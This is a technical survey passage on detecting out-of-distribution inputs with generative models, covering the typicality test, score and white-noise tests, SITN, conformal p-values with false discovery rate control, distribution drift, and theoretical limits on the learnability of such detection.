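Kirichenko and colleagues fitted flows to 1,792 features that EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, extracted from the images, instead of to the pixels. Flows fitted to SVHN or CelebA features had AUROCs close to 1 on the other datasets. The flow fitted to CIFAR-10 features reached only 0.73 on SVHN, but that was far better than on pixels, where the rankings were reversed. The features have more than half as many dimensions as the pixels, so high dimension alone cannot explain why flows fail on pixels.

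## The typicality test and other goodness-of-fit tests on generative models

Bishop's rule flags only inputs with a low likelihood, so it misses images of house numbers whose likelihood is higher than that of the training images. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues proposed a test that flags a batch if its average likelihood is unusually low or high.

### The typical set

The entropy H of a density p is the average of −log p(x) over draws from p. A batch of M inputs lies in the typical set if its own average is close to H:

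|(1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. By the law of large numbers, nearly every batch from p meets this condition if M is large enough.

Sometimes a single input is enough. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions and M = 1, the condition simplifies to

½ |d − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε,

which describes the thin shell at distance √d from the centre. In 3,072 dimensions, the standard deviation of −log p(x) is only about 39 nats, while its value for the uniformly grey image is 1,536 nats below H. That is a gap of 39 standard deviations, so typicality easily flags the image that most of the earlier scores rank as the most normal of all.

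This works because the log-density of a Gaussian sample is a sum over 3,072 independent coordinates, whose random variations largely cancel. The pixels of a photograph, however, are not independent. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, point out that the known proofs of this concentration cover only special families of distributions that do not describe natural images. In practice, the likelihoods of individual photographs vary a lot, and the test is much more useful on batches than on single images.

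### Running the test

The test needs a trained model, its training images and some held-out in-distribution images. It works as follows:

1. Estimate H by averaging −log p over the training images.
2. Draw 50 batches of size M, with replacement, from the held-out images, and compute how far each batch's average is from H.
3. Take the 99th percentile of these distances as the threshold.
4. Flag a new batch if its average is farther from H than the threshold.

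Suppose the model is a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and the OOD inputs have a variance of 0.98 in each coordinate instead of 1. Their average −log p is then about 31 nats, or 0.8 standard deviations, below the model's entropy H. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test would flag about 3% of single inputs but 91% of batches of 25.

H is defined as an average over the model's samples, but Nalisnick and colleagues got better results by averaging over the training images. With a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, the version that used samples flagged no NotMNIST batches of 10 or 25 images, while the version that used training images flagged 69% of the batches of 10 and all of the batches of 25. If the model matched the training distribution, the two estimates of H would agree. In its usual form, the test therefore compares new images with training images and uses the model only to compute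 each image's likelihood. An ordinary t-test on the same likelihoods did almost as well.

The threshold is also rough, because the 99th percentile of 50 values is close to their maximum, which a new in-distribution batch would exceed about 2% of the time. In the experiments, the false-alarm rate ranged from 0 to 5%.

### Results on batches

The table shows the share of OOD batches that the test flagged using Glow models trained on colour images. The false-alarm rate was between 0 and 2%.

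| Training set | OOD set | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

With ten images per batch, the test always detected the house numbers that Bishop's rule gets backwards. With the model trained on CIFAR-10, though, it flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100, since their proof that the test eventually detects any difference has an exception for subsets. But the two collections have different classes, and the exception applies when the typical set of the OOD data lies inside the model's, so CIFAR-100 would have to be the subset. A simpler explanation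 is that both collections come from the same larger set of small photographs, so their likelihoods are similar.

The test failed completely on a model trained on CelebA when the OOD set was CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Average likelihoods were so close that the CIFAR images were nearer to H than CelebA's test images were. Larger batches cannot help in such a case, because the test compares only averages.

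A Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test on the likelihoods can also detect a difference in their spread. With the ImageNet model and batches of 25 CIFAR-10 images, it flagged 89% of batches, while the typicality test flagged 74%. The KS test never flagged a batch of two images, probably because the usual large-sample formula cannot give a p-value below about 0.037 for a batch of that size.

The next table compares the typicality test with the KS test, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and the kernelized Stein discrepancy. It shows the share of batches of ten that each test flagged, using three models trained on FashionMNIST.

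| Test | Glow, MNIST | Glow, NotMNIST | PixelCNN, MNIST | PixelCNN, NotMNIST | VAE, MNIST | VAE, NotMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| KS on likelihoods | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MMD | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Stein discrepancy | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

Under PixelCNN, the likelihoods of NotMNIST and FashionMNIST overlapped almost perfectly. The typicality test therefore flagged only 1% of NotMNIST batches, no more than chance, while the MMD test flagged all of them. The MMD and Stein tests compared images using the gradients of the model's log-density with respect to the pixels. These gradients have one value per pixel, so they can differ even when the likelihoods are the same. On MNIST, though, both tests were much weaker than the typicality test. Nalisnick and colleagues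 also considered them too slow to use on colour images in a live system.

### Single images

Bomatter and colleagues applied typicality to single images, using a continuous flow trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 0.790 on SVHN, where the likelihood alone had tended to score SVHN images above CIFAR-10 images, but only 0.421 on CelebA.

The AUROC can fall below 0.5 when the OOD likelihoods have a similar average to the training likelihoods but vary less, because the OOD images then tend to score as more typical than the training data. For example, if both are Gaussian with the same mean and the OOD likelihoods have half the standard deviation, the AUROC is 0.30.

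The typicality test also made some odd errors that the SVHN result does not show. CIFAR-10 contains both the highest and the lowest likelihoods across the two test sets, and the images that the test ranked as most unusual were mostly simple CIFAR-10 pictures. A two-sided threshold does not remove the likelihood's bias towards simple images, so the simplest ones count as unusual.

### Typicality or estimation error

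If typicality explains the likelihood reversal, house numbers can have a high density and still lie outside the typical set, like the grey image. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that estimation error is the more likely cause, meaning that the trained model gives house numbers a higher density than they really have.

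One of their objections is that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Suppose each coordinate of a long vector is 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. The most probable vector is all ones, but the typical set contains only vectors with about 75% ones. Replacing one of those vectors with the vector of all ones gives a set of the same size with slightly higher probability, so neither size nor probability is a reason to prefer the typical set.

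This shows that typicality needs a further assumption about which OOD inputs to expect. A sensor stuck at 1 would produce the all-ones vector far more often than any particular mixed vector, so someone who expects such faults has a good reason to flag the all-ones vector.

Zhang and colleagues also object that typicality can only explain the reversal if the true CIFAR-10 distribution has a high density at house numbers. The distribution could then produce house numbers, so no detector could separate the two sets perfectly. An inaccurate model could even detect OOD inputs better than the true density. To show this, they treated a Glow model as the true distribution and briefly trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. With CelebA as the OOD set, the true density had an AUROC of 0.96 and the inaccurate copy had 0.98.

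They find it more reasonable to assume that CIFAR-10's distribution never produces house numbers and that any density the model assigns to them is an error. They admit that nobody can test this assumption.

The error could be very small. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million images, and a model moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 OOD images. Each OOD image is then slightly more probable than any real one, but the log-likelihood of each real image falls by only 0.01. If there are only 100 OOD images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to make them more probable than the real ones.

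Glow's likelihoods differ by much more than this, but smooth images may also fill a far smaller volume than textured ones, so Kamkari and colleagues' sheet-and-thread argument still applies.

On this view, the typicality test works because it compensates for a known error in the model. If the model gives some OOD images too high a likelihood, a test that flags high likelihoods will detect them.

Wang and colleagues are more sympathetic to typicality. When they fitted a multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10 pixels and flagged images with a low likelihood, the AUROC on SVHN was 0.02. Since the reversal occurs in such a simple model, they doubt that a peculiarity of deep networks causes it. But a single Gaussian is a very poor model of photographs, so this experiment does not rule out estimation error as the cause.

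In another experiment, they trained a variational autoencoder on CIFAR-10 and treated it as the true distribution, so the true density was known. They made outliers by setting half of each latent code to zero. These outliers had a higher likelihood than ordinary samples under the true model, so a perfect density estimate can produce the reversal. However, setting codes to zero moves them towards the centre of a Gaussian by construction, and the experiment does not show that house numbers do the same relative to CIFAR-10. It also showed that density estimates are unreliable away from the training data. An energy-based model trained on 80,000 samples from the autoencoder separated outliers from ordinary samples much less clearly than the true model did.

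Other evidence points towards estimation error. Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, trained two Glow models on FashionMNIST with different optimisers. The models had almost the same likelihood on test images (3.02 and 3.04 bits per dimension), but the typicality test's AUROC on MNIST was 0.70 with one and 0.48 with the other. The true distribution was the same for both, so the difference must come from how each model behaves away from its training data. Changing a flow's architecture reversed the ranking in experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues, which also suggests estimation error.

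The two explanations are partly compatible, because Nalisnick and colleagues describe the typical set of the model rather than that of the true distribution. Typicality explains how a model can give images a high density and never generate them, but not why house numbers are among those images, which estimation error seems to explain better.

Estimation error can also undermine the typicality test. In *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions*, Laine and Tomlin (2020) drew data from a mixture of 20 Gaussians in 100 dimensions and fitted five models of the same form. Each model used only about 12 of its 20 components and spread them over the gaps between the true clusters. Nearly all real data lay in each model's typical set, but only about 40% of each model's samples lay in the true distribution's typical set. A typicality test with such a model would accept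 many inputs from the gaps. Laine and Tomlin propose training several models and flagging inputs that are atypical under any of them, which helps only if the models' errors differ.

### Tests that use more than the likelihood

Very different images can have the same likelihood. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model converts an image into a sequence of values that should be independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. For one kind of outlier, the first two values are the coordinates of a random point on a circle of radius √2, and the rest of the sequence repeats them. The average squared value is exactly 1, so a typicality test on the sequence does not flag it, even though the values are clearly not independent.

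Their white-noise test looks for such repetition. It subtracts PixelCNN's prediction from each pixel value and rescales the remainder. For in-distribution images and an accurate model, these residuals are uncorrelated. The test then computes the Box–Pierce statistic,

Q = d Σ ρ̂ₗ²,

where ρ̂ₗ is the correlation between residuals l places apart. Wang and colleagues included only the distances that correspond to vertical neighbours in the image, because the others mostly added noise.

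When trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, a version that replaced PixelCNN with linear predictions had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.83 for the PixelCNN version. This suggests that the two datasets differ in low-level texture that even a linear model can detect. The linear version reached only 0.60 when the OOD images were CIFAR-100 photographs of classes unlike any in CIFAR-10. Applying it to the residuals of a variational autoencoder instead of raw pixels raised this to 0.84.

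Density of states estimation, which Warren Morningstar and co-workers introduced in 2021, combines several statistics of the same image. It computes each statistic for the training images and fits a one-dimensional kernel density estimate to its values. For a new image, it adds up the log-densities of the statistics and flags the image if the total is low. Unlike a simple threshold, this flags values that are unusually high, unusually low or in a gap between common values.

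For a flow, the usual statistics are the log-likelihood and the two terms that add up to it, the Gaussian log-density of the code and the log-determinant. Looking at the two terms separately can reveal errors that cancel in the sum. For example, if the Gaussian log-density is 500 nats too high and the log-determinant is 500 nats too low, the log-likelihood looks normal. However, adding the log-densities of the three statistics treats them as independent, which they cannot be because the log-likelihood is the sum of the other two.

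Bergamin and colleagues combined typicality with a test that the statistician C. R. Rao proposed in 1948. Rao's score statistic is

S = ∇ℓ(θ)ᵀ I(θ)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ),

where ℓ(θ) is the log-likelihood of the new inputs as a function of the model's parameters θ. After training, the gradient ∇ℓ averages roughly zero over the training images, because no small change to the parameters would make them more likely. A large gradient means that a small change to the model would make the new inputs much more likely. The matrix I(θ), called the Fisher information, is the covariance of the gradient under the model, so S is a squared Mahalanobis distance between the gradient and zero. The full matrix is far too large to invert for a neural network, and Bergamin and colleagues kept only its diagonal.

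A Gaussian example shows what each test misses. The model has learned the correct mean of zero, and S is proportional to the squared length of the sum of the inputs.

- Typicality misses inputs of normal length that all point in a similar direction. Take two Gaussian samples in 3,072 dimensions and make every coordinate positive. Their lengths are unchanged, so typicality cannot detect the change. But the squared length of their sum rises from about 6,144 to about 10,055, a difference of 25 standard deviations.
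- The score test misses the grey image. The gradient there is zero, so S has its lowest possible value, while typicality flags the image easily.

The first advantage disappears for a single input in this example, because the statistic is then the input's squared length, and making the coordinates positive does not change that length.

Fisher's method combines the two tests. Each test gives a p-value, and the combined statistic for k tests is

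X² = −2 Σ ln pⱼ.

If the input is in-distribution and the tests are independent, X² follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. For example, p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 give X² = 12.1 and a combined p-value of 0.017, which is stronger evidence than either test provides alone. If the tests were strongly dependent, the method would count the same evidence twice, but Bergamin and colleagues found that the two statistics were nearly uncorrelated and that X² followed the expected distribution for a PixelCNN++ model trained on FashionMNIST.

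The table shows some of their AUROCs for single images. Density of states estimation here combines the same two statistics as Fisher's method.

| Training set and OOD set | Model | Typicality | Score test | Fisher's method | Density of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | PixelCNN++ (with dropout) | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.937 | 0.882 |
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | Glow | 0.481 | 0.911 | 0.860 | 0.890 |
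| CIFAR-10, SVHN | PixelCNN++ | 0.650 | 0.707 | 0.730 | 0.724 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Glow | 0.865 | 0.794 | 0.868 | 0.851 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Glow | 0.551 | 0.580 | 0.584 | 0.584 |

Combining the tests helps when one of them fails, but a test that fails completely also worsens the combined result, as in the second row. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Fisher's method beat the better of its two components for three of five models, usually by a small margin. For PixelCNN++ on this pair, the unrescaled gradient length did better, at 0.79 to 0.80, but it failed badly for models trained on SVHN. None of the methods was much better than chance on CIFAR-100.

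### One image as a batch of 3,072 numbers

Flows allow a different kind of goodness-of-fit test. The coordinates of a standard Gaussian are independent, so the code of one in-distribution 32×32 colour image should look like 3,072 independent draws from a one-dimensional normal distribution, which is enough for classical tests.

The crudest such test checks only the length of the code, which should be close to √d. Nalisnick and colleagues included a batch version in their comparison. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST, it detected all NotMNIST batches of ten but no MNIST batches. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it detected only 35% of SVHN batches of 25.

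Signal in the Noise (SITN), by Bomatter and colleagues, checks the code more thoroughly. It runs a continuous flow backwards to turn the image into a code, then computes two statistics. The first, the Anderson–Darling statistic, compares the distribution of the code's 3,072 values with a standard normal distribution. It detects a wrong mean, variance or shape but does not depend on the order of the values. Sorting them from smallest to largest would leave the statistic unchanged, although the sorted code would look nothing like noise.

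The second statistic covers the order. A Fourier transform splits the code into frequencies, and the power spectrum records how strong each frequency is. The statistic is

S = σ/μ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the power across frequencies. For independent Gaussian values, the power follows an exponential distribution, whose mean and standard deviation are equal, so S is close to 1. Correlations concentrate the power in fewer frequencies and raise S. In the extreme case of a code that alternates between 1 and −1, a single frequency has all the power and S is about 55. Multiplying every value by the same factor leaves S unchanged, but the Anderson–Darling statistic detects that.

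SITN converts each of its two statistics into a percentile among held-out in-distribution images and uses the larger percentile as the score. This score needs its own calibration because, if the statistics were independent, flagging images above the 95th percentile of either would give a false-alarm rate of 9.75%, not 5%. Bomatter and colleagues calibrate the score with a second set of held-out images.

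The table compares the AUROCs of typicality, density of states estimation and SITN on the same continuous flows.

| Training set | OOD set | Typicality | Density of states | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
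| CelebA | SVHN | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

SITN had the highest average, and its ranking was never reversed. The CelebA result is the weakest, but it comes from a fair version of the test. Bomatter and colleagues shrank the CelebA images to the size of CIFAR-10 images, because enlarging the CIFAR-10 images would blur them and make the two sets trivially easy to separate. Enlarging instead of shrinking was alone enough to raise another detector's AUROC on this pair from 0.502 to 0.999.

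On 19 kinds of artificial corruption applied to CIFAR-10, SITN had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for density of states estimation and 0.69 for typicality. It was weakest on reduced contrast (0.60) and fog (0.64). Of the two statistics, Anderson–Darling was better at detecting changes in brightness, and the power spectrum was better at detecting motion blur.

SITN wrongly flags some ordinary CIFAR-10 images with plain backgrounds, because large areas of constant colour remain in the code as smooth patches, which the Anderson–Darling statistic picks up. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the network's architecture causes this. House numbers often have plain backgrounds too, so this flaw may account for part of the high AUROC on SVHN. It cannot explain all of SITN's success, because the model trained on SVHN also detected CIFAR-10's more complicated images.

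### Why an OOD image can have an ordinary code

Bomatter and colleagues argue that OOD images must map to unusual codes because a flow is invertible and conserves probability. This is correct for whole distributions, because a perfect flow that turns the in-distribution images into a standard Gaussian must turn any other distribution of images into a different distribution.

An OOD image can have an ordinary code. The flow conserves probability, so a set of images with almost no probability maps to a set of codes with almost no probability. But any small enough region of the Gaussian's thin shell also has almost no probability, so those codes can all lie within the shell and look ordinary. Every ordinary code also corresponds to some image, and if the flow is imperfect, that image may be OOD.

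Le Lan and Dinh's argument about coordinates implies that even a perfect flow can give an OOD image an ordinary code. Suppose the 3,072 coordinates of an in-distribution image are independent, and each lies near −10 or 10, with a standard deviation of 1 around either value. The simplest flow transforms each coordinate separately and squeezes the gap between −10 and 10 into a tiny interval around 0. An OOD image with ten coordinates at 0 and the rest ordinary then has a code with ten zeros among 3,072 values, which barely affect either SITN statistic. But the image's log-density is about 490 nats, or 12 standard deviations, below average, so Bishop's rule would flag it.

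The missing evidence is in the log-determinant, which SITN ignores. Bomatter and colleagues present this as an advantage because it avoids the likelihood's bias towards simple images. SITN would still flag an image with all 3,072 coordinates in the gap, because its code would be almost entirely zeros. The method is therefore best suited to departures that affect much of the image.

Their paper also analyses how often SITN would miss OOD data whose codes are Gaussian with the wrong variance. The proof that such codes arise assumes that an image and its code have the same length. A flow does not generally preserve length, so the analysis does not support the general claim.

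Training also doesn't determine whether OOD images have unusual codes, because it uses only in-distribution images, and many different flows map those images to the same Gaussian while sending OOD images to different places. The result depends on how a particular network behaves on inputs it never saw in training. In the experiments, the network often left visible patterns, such as checkerboards, in the codes of OOD images. But the AUROC on CelebA was 0.671, which means many faces had codes no more unusual than those of CIFAR-10 images.

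These patterns may come mostly from low-level texture. On the four dataset pairs that both papers tested, Wang and colleagues' linear white-noise test had nearly the same AUROCs as SITN. The linear test scored 0.95 and 0.67 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and CelebA, and 0.90 and 0.99 for CelebA against CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The match could be partly coincidence, because the two papers prepared their images separately, but it suggests that SITN detects much the same differences as a linear model of neighbouring pixels. That linear model was poor at recognising new classes in CIFAR-100, a test that Bomatter and colleagues did not run.

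## Conformal p-values and the limits of any guarantee

SITN ranks each new image against held-out in-distribution images. The same step, which statisticians call conformal inference, can turn any score from the earlier sections into a test with a controlled false-alarm rate. It requires no assumption about density or dimension, but it does not guarantee that the test will detect anything.

### A p-value from any score

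The developer fits the detector on one part of the in-distribution data and sets aside n other inputs, called the calibration set. The conformal p-value of a new input x is

p = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1).

A detector that flags x whenever p ≤ α has a false-alarm rate of at most α. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) proves this bound assuming the n calibration inputs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition.

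Suppose no two scores are equal. The n + 1 scores have (n + 1)! equally likely orderings. The new input comes first in n! of them, second in another n!, and so on, so its rank from the top is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to n + 1. The p-value is this rank divided by n + 1, so the probability that p is at most k/(n + 1) is exactly k/(n + 1). Ties can only raise p, which makes false alarms rarer.

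The proof uses only the ranks of the scores, so it holds for inputs of any dimension. The calibration inputs must be held out from training, though, because many detectors give their own training data unusually low scores, and comparing new inputs with those would make the p-values too small.

In the example from the first section, ten held-out images had scores of 1 through 10. The OOD image at 9.5 has a conformal p-value of 2/11, or 0.18. The one at 12 scores higher than all ten held-out images but has a p-value of 1/11, or 0.09, so a test at the 5% level could never flag it. With 999 held-out images, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

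A poor score still produces valid p-values. If the score is a random number that ignores the image, the false-alarm rate is correct, but the power is only equal to that rate. If the score is −log p(x) under a standard Gaussian, the uniformly grey image scores below every calibration image, so its p-value is 1.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, and a developer usually has just one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) examines how far the actual false-alarm rate can differ from the intended one. If (n + 1)α is a whole number ℓ and the scores are continuous, the actual rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution across calibration sets. With 999 calibration images and α = 0.01, its mean is 1% and its standard deviation is about 0.3 percentage points. With α = 0.001, about 14% of calibration sets give a false-alarm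 rate more than twice the intended one.

Bates and colleagues correct for this by raising the p-values enough to keep the false-alarm rate within its limit at every threshold for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration images, one version of the correction raises the smallest p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046.

### Rare OOD inputs and false discoveries

When OOD inputs are rare, even a detector much better than the baseline in the first section raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are OOD, and a detector has a power of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags 90 of the OOD inputs and 999 of the 99,900 in-distribution ones, so only about 8% of its 1,089 alarms are correct.

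The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of flagged inputs that are in fact in-distribution, here about 92%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps it below a chosen level α by setting the threshold after looking at all m p-values:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most rα/m.
3. Flag the r inputs with the smallest p-values.

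A threshold of t produces at most about mt false alarms. At t = rα/m, this bound is rα, a share α of the r flagged inputs.

Suppose four of ten inputs have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.035, and the other six have p-values above 0.2. With α = 0.1, the first four limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, so the procedure flags four inputs. The Bonferroni correction would flag only the two with p-values below 0.01.

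Conformal p-values from one calibration set of n inputs are not independent. If the calibration set contains too few high scores, every new input gets a p-value that is too small. Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between the p-values of two in-distribution inputs is 1/(n + 2). This is tiny, but its effect accumulates over a large batch. Fisher's method assumes independence, so its false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 20% when the batch is three times the size of the calibration set.

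*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works under a particular kind of positive dependence, in which a larger p-value for one in-distribution input never makes large p-values for the others less likely. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values have this property if the scores are continuous and the in-distribution inputs are independent, so under these conditions the procedure controls the FDR, again on average over calibration sets.

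The experiments used tabular datasets with 6 to 40 features, an isolation forest, and a refinement of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. One test input in ten was an outlier, and the target FDR was 0.2. The table compares standard p-values with corrected ones, and its FDR columns give the 90th percentile across random splits of the data.

| Dataset | FDR, standard | FDR, corrected | Average power, standard | Average power, corrected |
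|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 0.228 | 0.198 | 0.981 | 0.980 |
| Credit card | 0.228 | 0.202 | 0.679 | 0.611 |
| Digits | 0.266 | 0.173 | 0.417 | 0.096 |
| ALOI | 0.048 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correction barely reduced power on the easy Shuttle data but removed most of it on Digits. On ALOI, the FDR was well below its limit, but the detector found almost no outliers.

Detecting rare OOD inputs also requires a large calibration set. In the example with 100,000 inputs, a target FDR of 10% and n = 999, the procedure can use the smallest possible p-value, 0.001, as its cutoff only if at least 1,000 inputs have that p-value. About 100 in-distribution inputs and at most 100 OOD inputs will have it, so the procedure will almost never flag anything. Flagging 90 OOD inputs would take roughly 10,000 calibration inputs, as many as in CIFAR-10's test set, and the 90 would have to outscore all of them.

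### When the in-distribution data drift

If a hospital replaces its scanner, ordinary new scans are no longer exchangeable with the old calibration scans. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and the new scanner raises them by half a standard deviation. A threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate then has a false-alarm rate of 3.4%, and the p-values alone don't show whether the scanner or the patients have changed.

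One remedy is to give more weight to calibration inputs that resemble current ones. *ConfHit* (2026) recalls a formula by Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès, which for scores that are higher for unusual inputs becomes

p = [w(x) + Σ w(xᵢ) · 1{s(xᵢ) ≥ s(x)}] / [w(x) + Σ w(xᵢ)].

Here s is the score, the sums run over the calibration inputs, and w(x) is the density of the new in-distribution data at x divided by that of the old.

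Suppose a calibration set contains 500 daytime and 499 night-time photographs, but 90% of the photographs in use are now taken at night. Night photographs get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and daytime ones 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If 20 calibration photographs, all taken at night, score at least as high as a new night photograph, the weighting raises the new photograph's p-value from 0.021 to 0.038.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) reports a case where weighting brought the FDR back under control. It also states the main condition, that the calibration data must cover everything the new in-distribution data can contain. For example, weighting daytime and night-time photographs cannot correct for snow in new photographs if none of the calibration photographs show it.

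The weights must also be right. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) notes that the shift may be known when the developer selected the calibration data by recorded characteristics. Otherwise the developer has to estimate w, usually from the incoming stream, which may itself contain OOD inputs. An image unlike anything in the calibration set could then get an enormous weight. If w(x) is 10,000 and the 999 calibration weights average 1, the p-value is at least 0.909, so the detector accepts an image it should flag.

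Other recent work monitors the stream for a change instead of correcting each p-value. *WATCH* (2025) accumulates evidence from weighted p-values over time. Under its null hypothesis, the inputs may shift as the estimated weights describe, but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. An alarm should therefore mean that this relation has changed or that the weights describe the shift badly.

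*When Your Model Stops Working* ranks each new observation among all earlier ones. After a shift, the ranks are no longer uniform, but they move back toward uniformity as post-shift observations join the comparison set, so the monitor has to detect the shift early. If a shift begins after 1,000 observations, post-shift observations make up 90% of the comparison set after another 9,000.

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that outliers hidden in the calibration set usually make the test too cautious. If 10 of 999 calibration images are OOD and have the highest scores, a new OOD image that scores no higher than those ten has a p-value of at least 0.011, and a test at the 1% level misses it. If the hidden outliers score lower than ordinary images, as house numbers do when low likelihood counts as unusual, they can raise the false-alarm rate above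 its limit.

### No score works against every out-distribution

Calibration can control the false alarm rate because the developer can measure it on in-distribution data. Power depends on where the OOD inputs fall. Any useful detector accepts some inputs, and if all the OOD inputs are among them, its power is zero.

Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, for practically any score, there is an out-distribution on which the power equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold, so the AUROC is 0.5. This holds even if the score uses perfect knowledge of the in-distribution.

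The proof relies on many different inputs having the same score. It starts with the in-distribution and, among the inputs that share each score, moves some probability from one group to the rest. This changes the distribution of inputs but not the distribution of scores, so any threshold flags the same share of inputs from the old and new distributions. The construction fails only when the score almost always identifies the input uniquely, because then there is no probability to move.

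Their example is a standard Gaussian in two dimensions, scored by its log-density. Flipping the sign of the second coordinate whenever a sample's coordinates have opposite signs puts every sample in the upper right or lower left quarter of the plane, but leaves its distance from the centre, and hence its density, unchanged. The score cannot detect this change, or one that moves every sample onto the diagonal line through the centre while keeping its distance.

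Some of these cases are easy to detect with a batch of inputs. Maximum mean discrepancy with a Gaussian kernel would detect both changes in a large enough batch because it compares the points themselves, but a typicality test would miss them because it uses only the log-densities.

The theorem is less damaging than it sounds because it counts every distribution other than the training distribution as OOD. By that definition, a stream of only CIFAR-10 frogs is OOD for a CIFAR-10 model, although no single frog should be flagged. The OOD inputs in the theorem's construction could all have come from the in-distribution too, so a developer may reasonably not care about missing them. But the theorem means that anyone claiming good detection has to specify which out-distributions the claim covers.

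### When detection can be learned

The natural restriction is to consider only OOD inputs that never coincide with in-distribution ones. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether this is enough. They call detection learnable for a collection of in-distributions and out-distributions if one algorithm, trained only on in-distribution data, approaches the lowest error its classifiers can achieve at a rate that holds for the whole collection.

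When in-distribution and OOD inputs overlap, no single rule is best for every mix of the two. Suppose in-distribution inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, OOD inputs are uniform between 0.5 and 1.5, and a share α of the test inputs is OOD. The best rule accepts inputs between 0.5 and 1 if α is below one half and flags them if it is above. The algorithm has to use one rule without information about α. If it accepts the overlap and α turns out to be 0.9, its error is 0.45, while the best rule's is 0.05.

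Fang and colleagues generalise this into a necessary condition. The lowest achievable error must be a straight-line function of α, because the error of any fixed rule is. In the example, the lowest achievable error rises to 0.25 at α = 0.5 and then falls, so the condition fails.

Even when the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data don't overlap, detection may not be learnable. Fang and colleagues prove this for classifiers with a finite VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. The proof also assumes that the family can flag any given point and that its classifiers can accept infinitely many points. A finite VC dimension guarantees learning in ordinary classification but not here, because the training data contain no out-of-distribution examples.

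*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) re-examines these results under a weaker requirement, non-uniform learning. Uniform learning requires one sample size to be enough for every distribution in the collection. In non-uniform learning, the number of samples may depend on the distribution, as long as the algorithm eventually reaches the desired accuracy.

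Even non-uniform learning is not guaranteed when the in-distribution and OOD distributions are disjoint. Garov and Chaudhuri show that no algorithm can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) for every pair of disjoint distributions, where α is the fraction of inputs that are OOD. If 10% of inputs are OOD, this bound is 9%, hardly better than the 10% error from flagging nothing.

They also disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough when some classifier in the family makes no errors. In their counterexample, each classifier flags a single point between 0 and 1 and accepts the rest. All OOD inputs fall on one such point, and a learner cannot identify that point from samples drawn elsewhere in the interval.

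Adding assumptions makes detection learnable in several cases:

| Assumption, besides no overlap | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A known minimum gap between in-distribution and OOD inputs | Yes | If the in-distribution region has a known maximum size |
| A known limit on how abruptly the in-distribution or OOD density can change | Yes | If the in-distribution region has a known maximum size |
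| A convex in-distribution region | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| A convex region and an in-distribution density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

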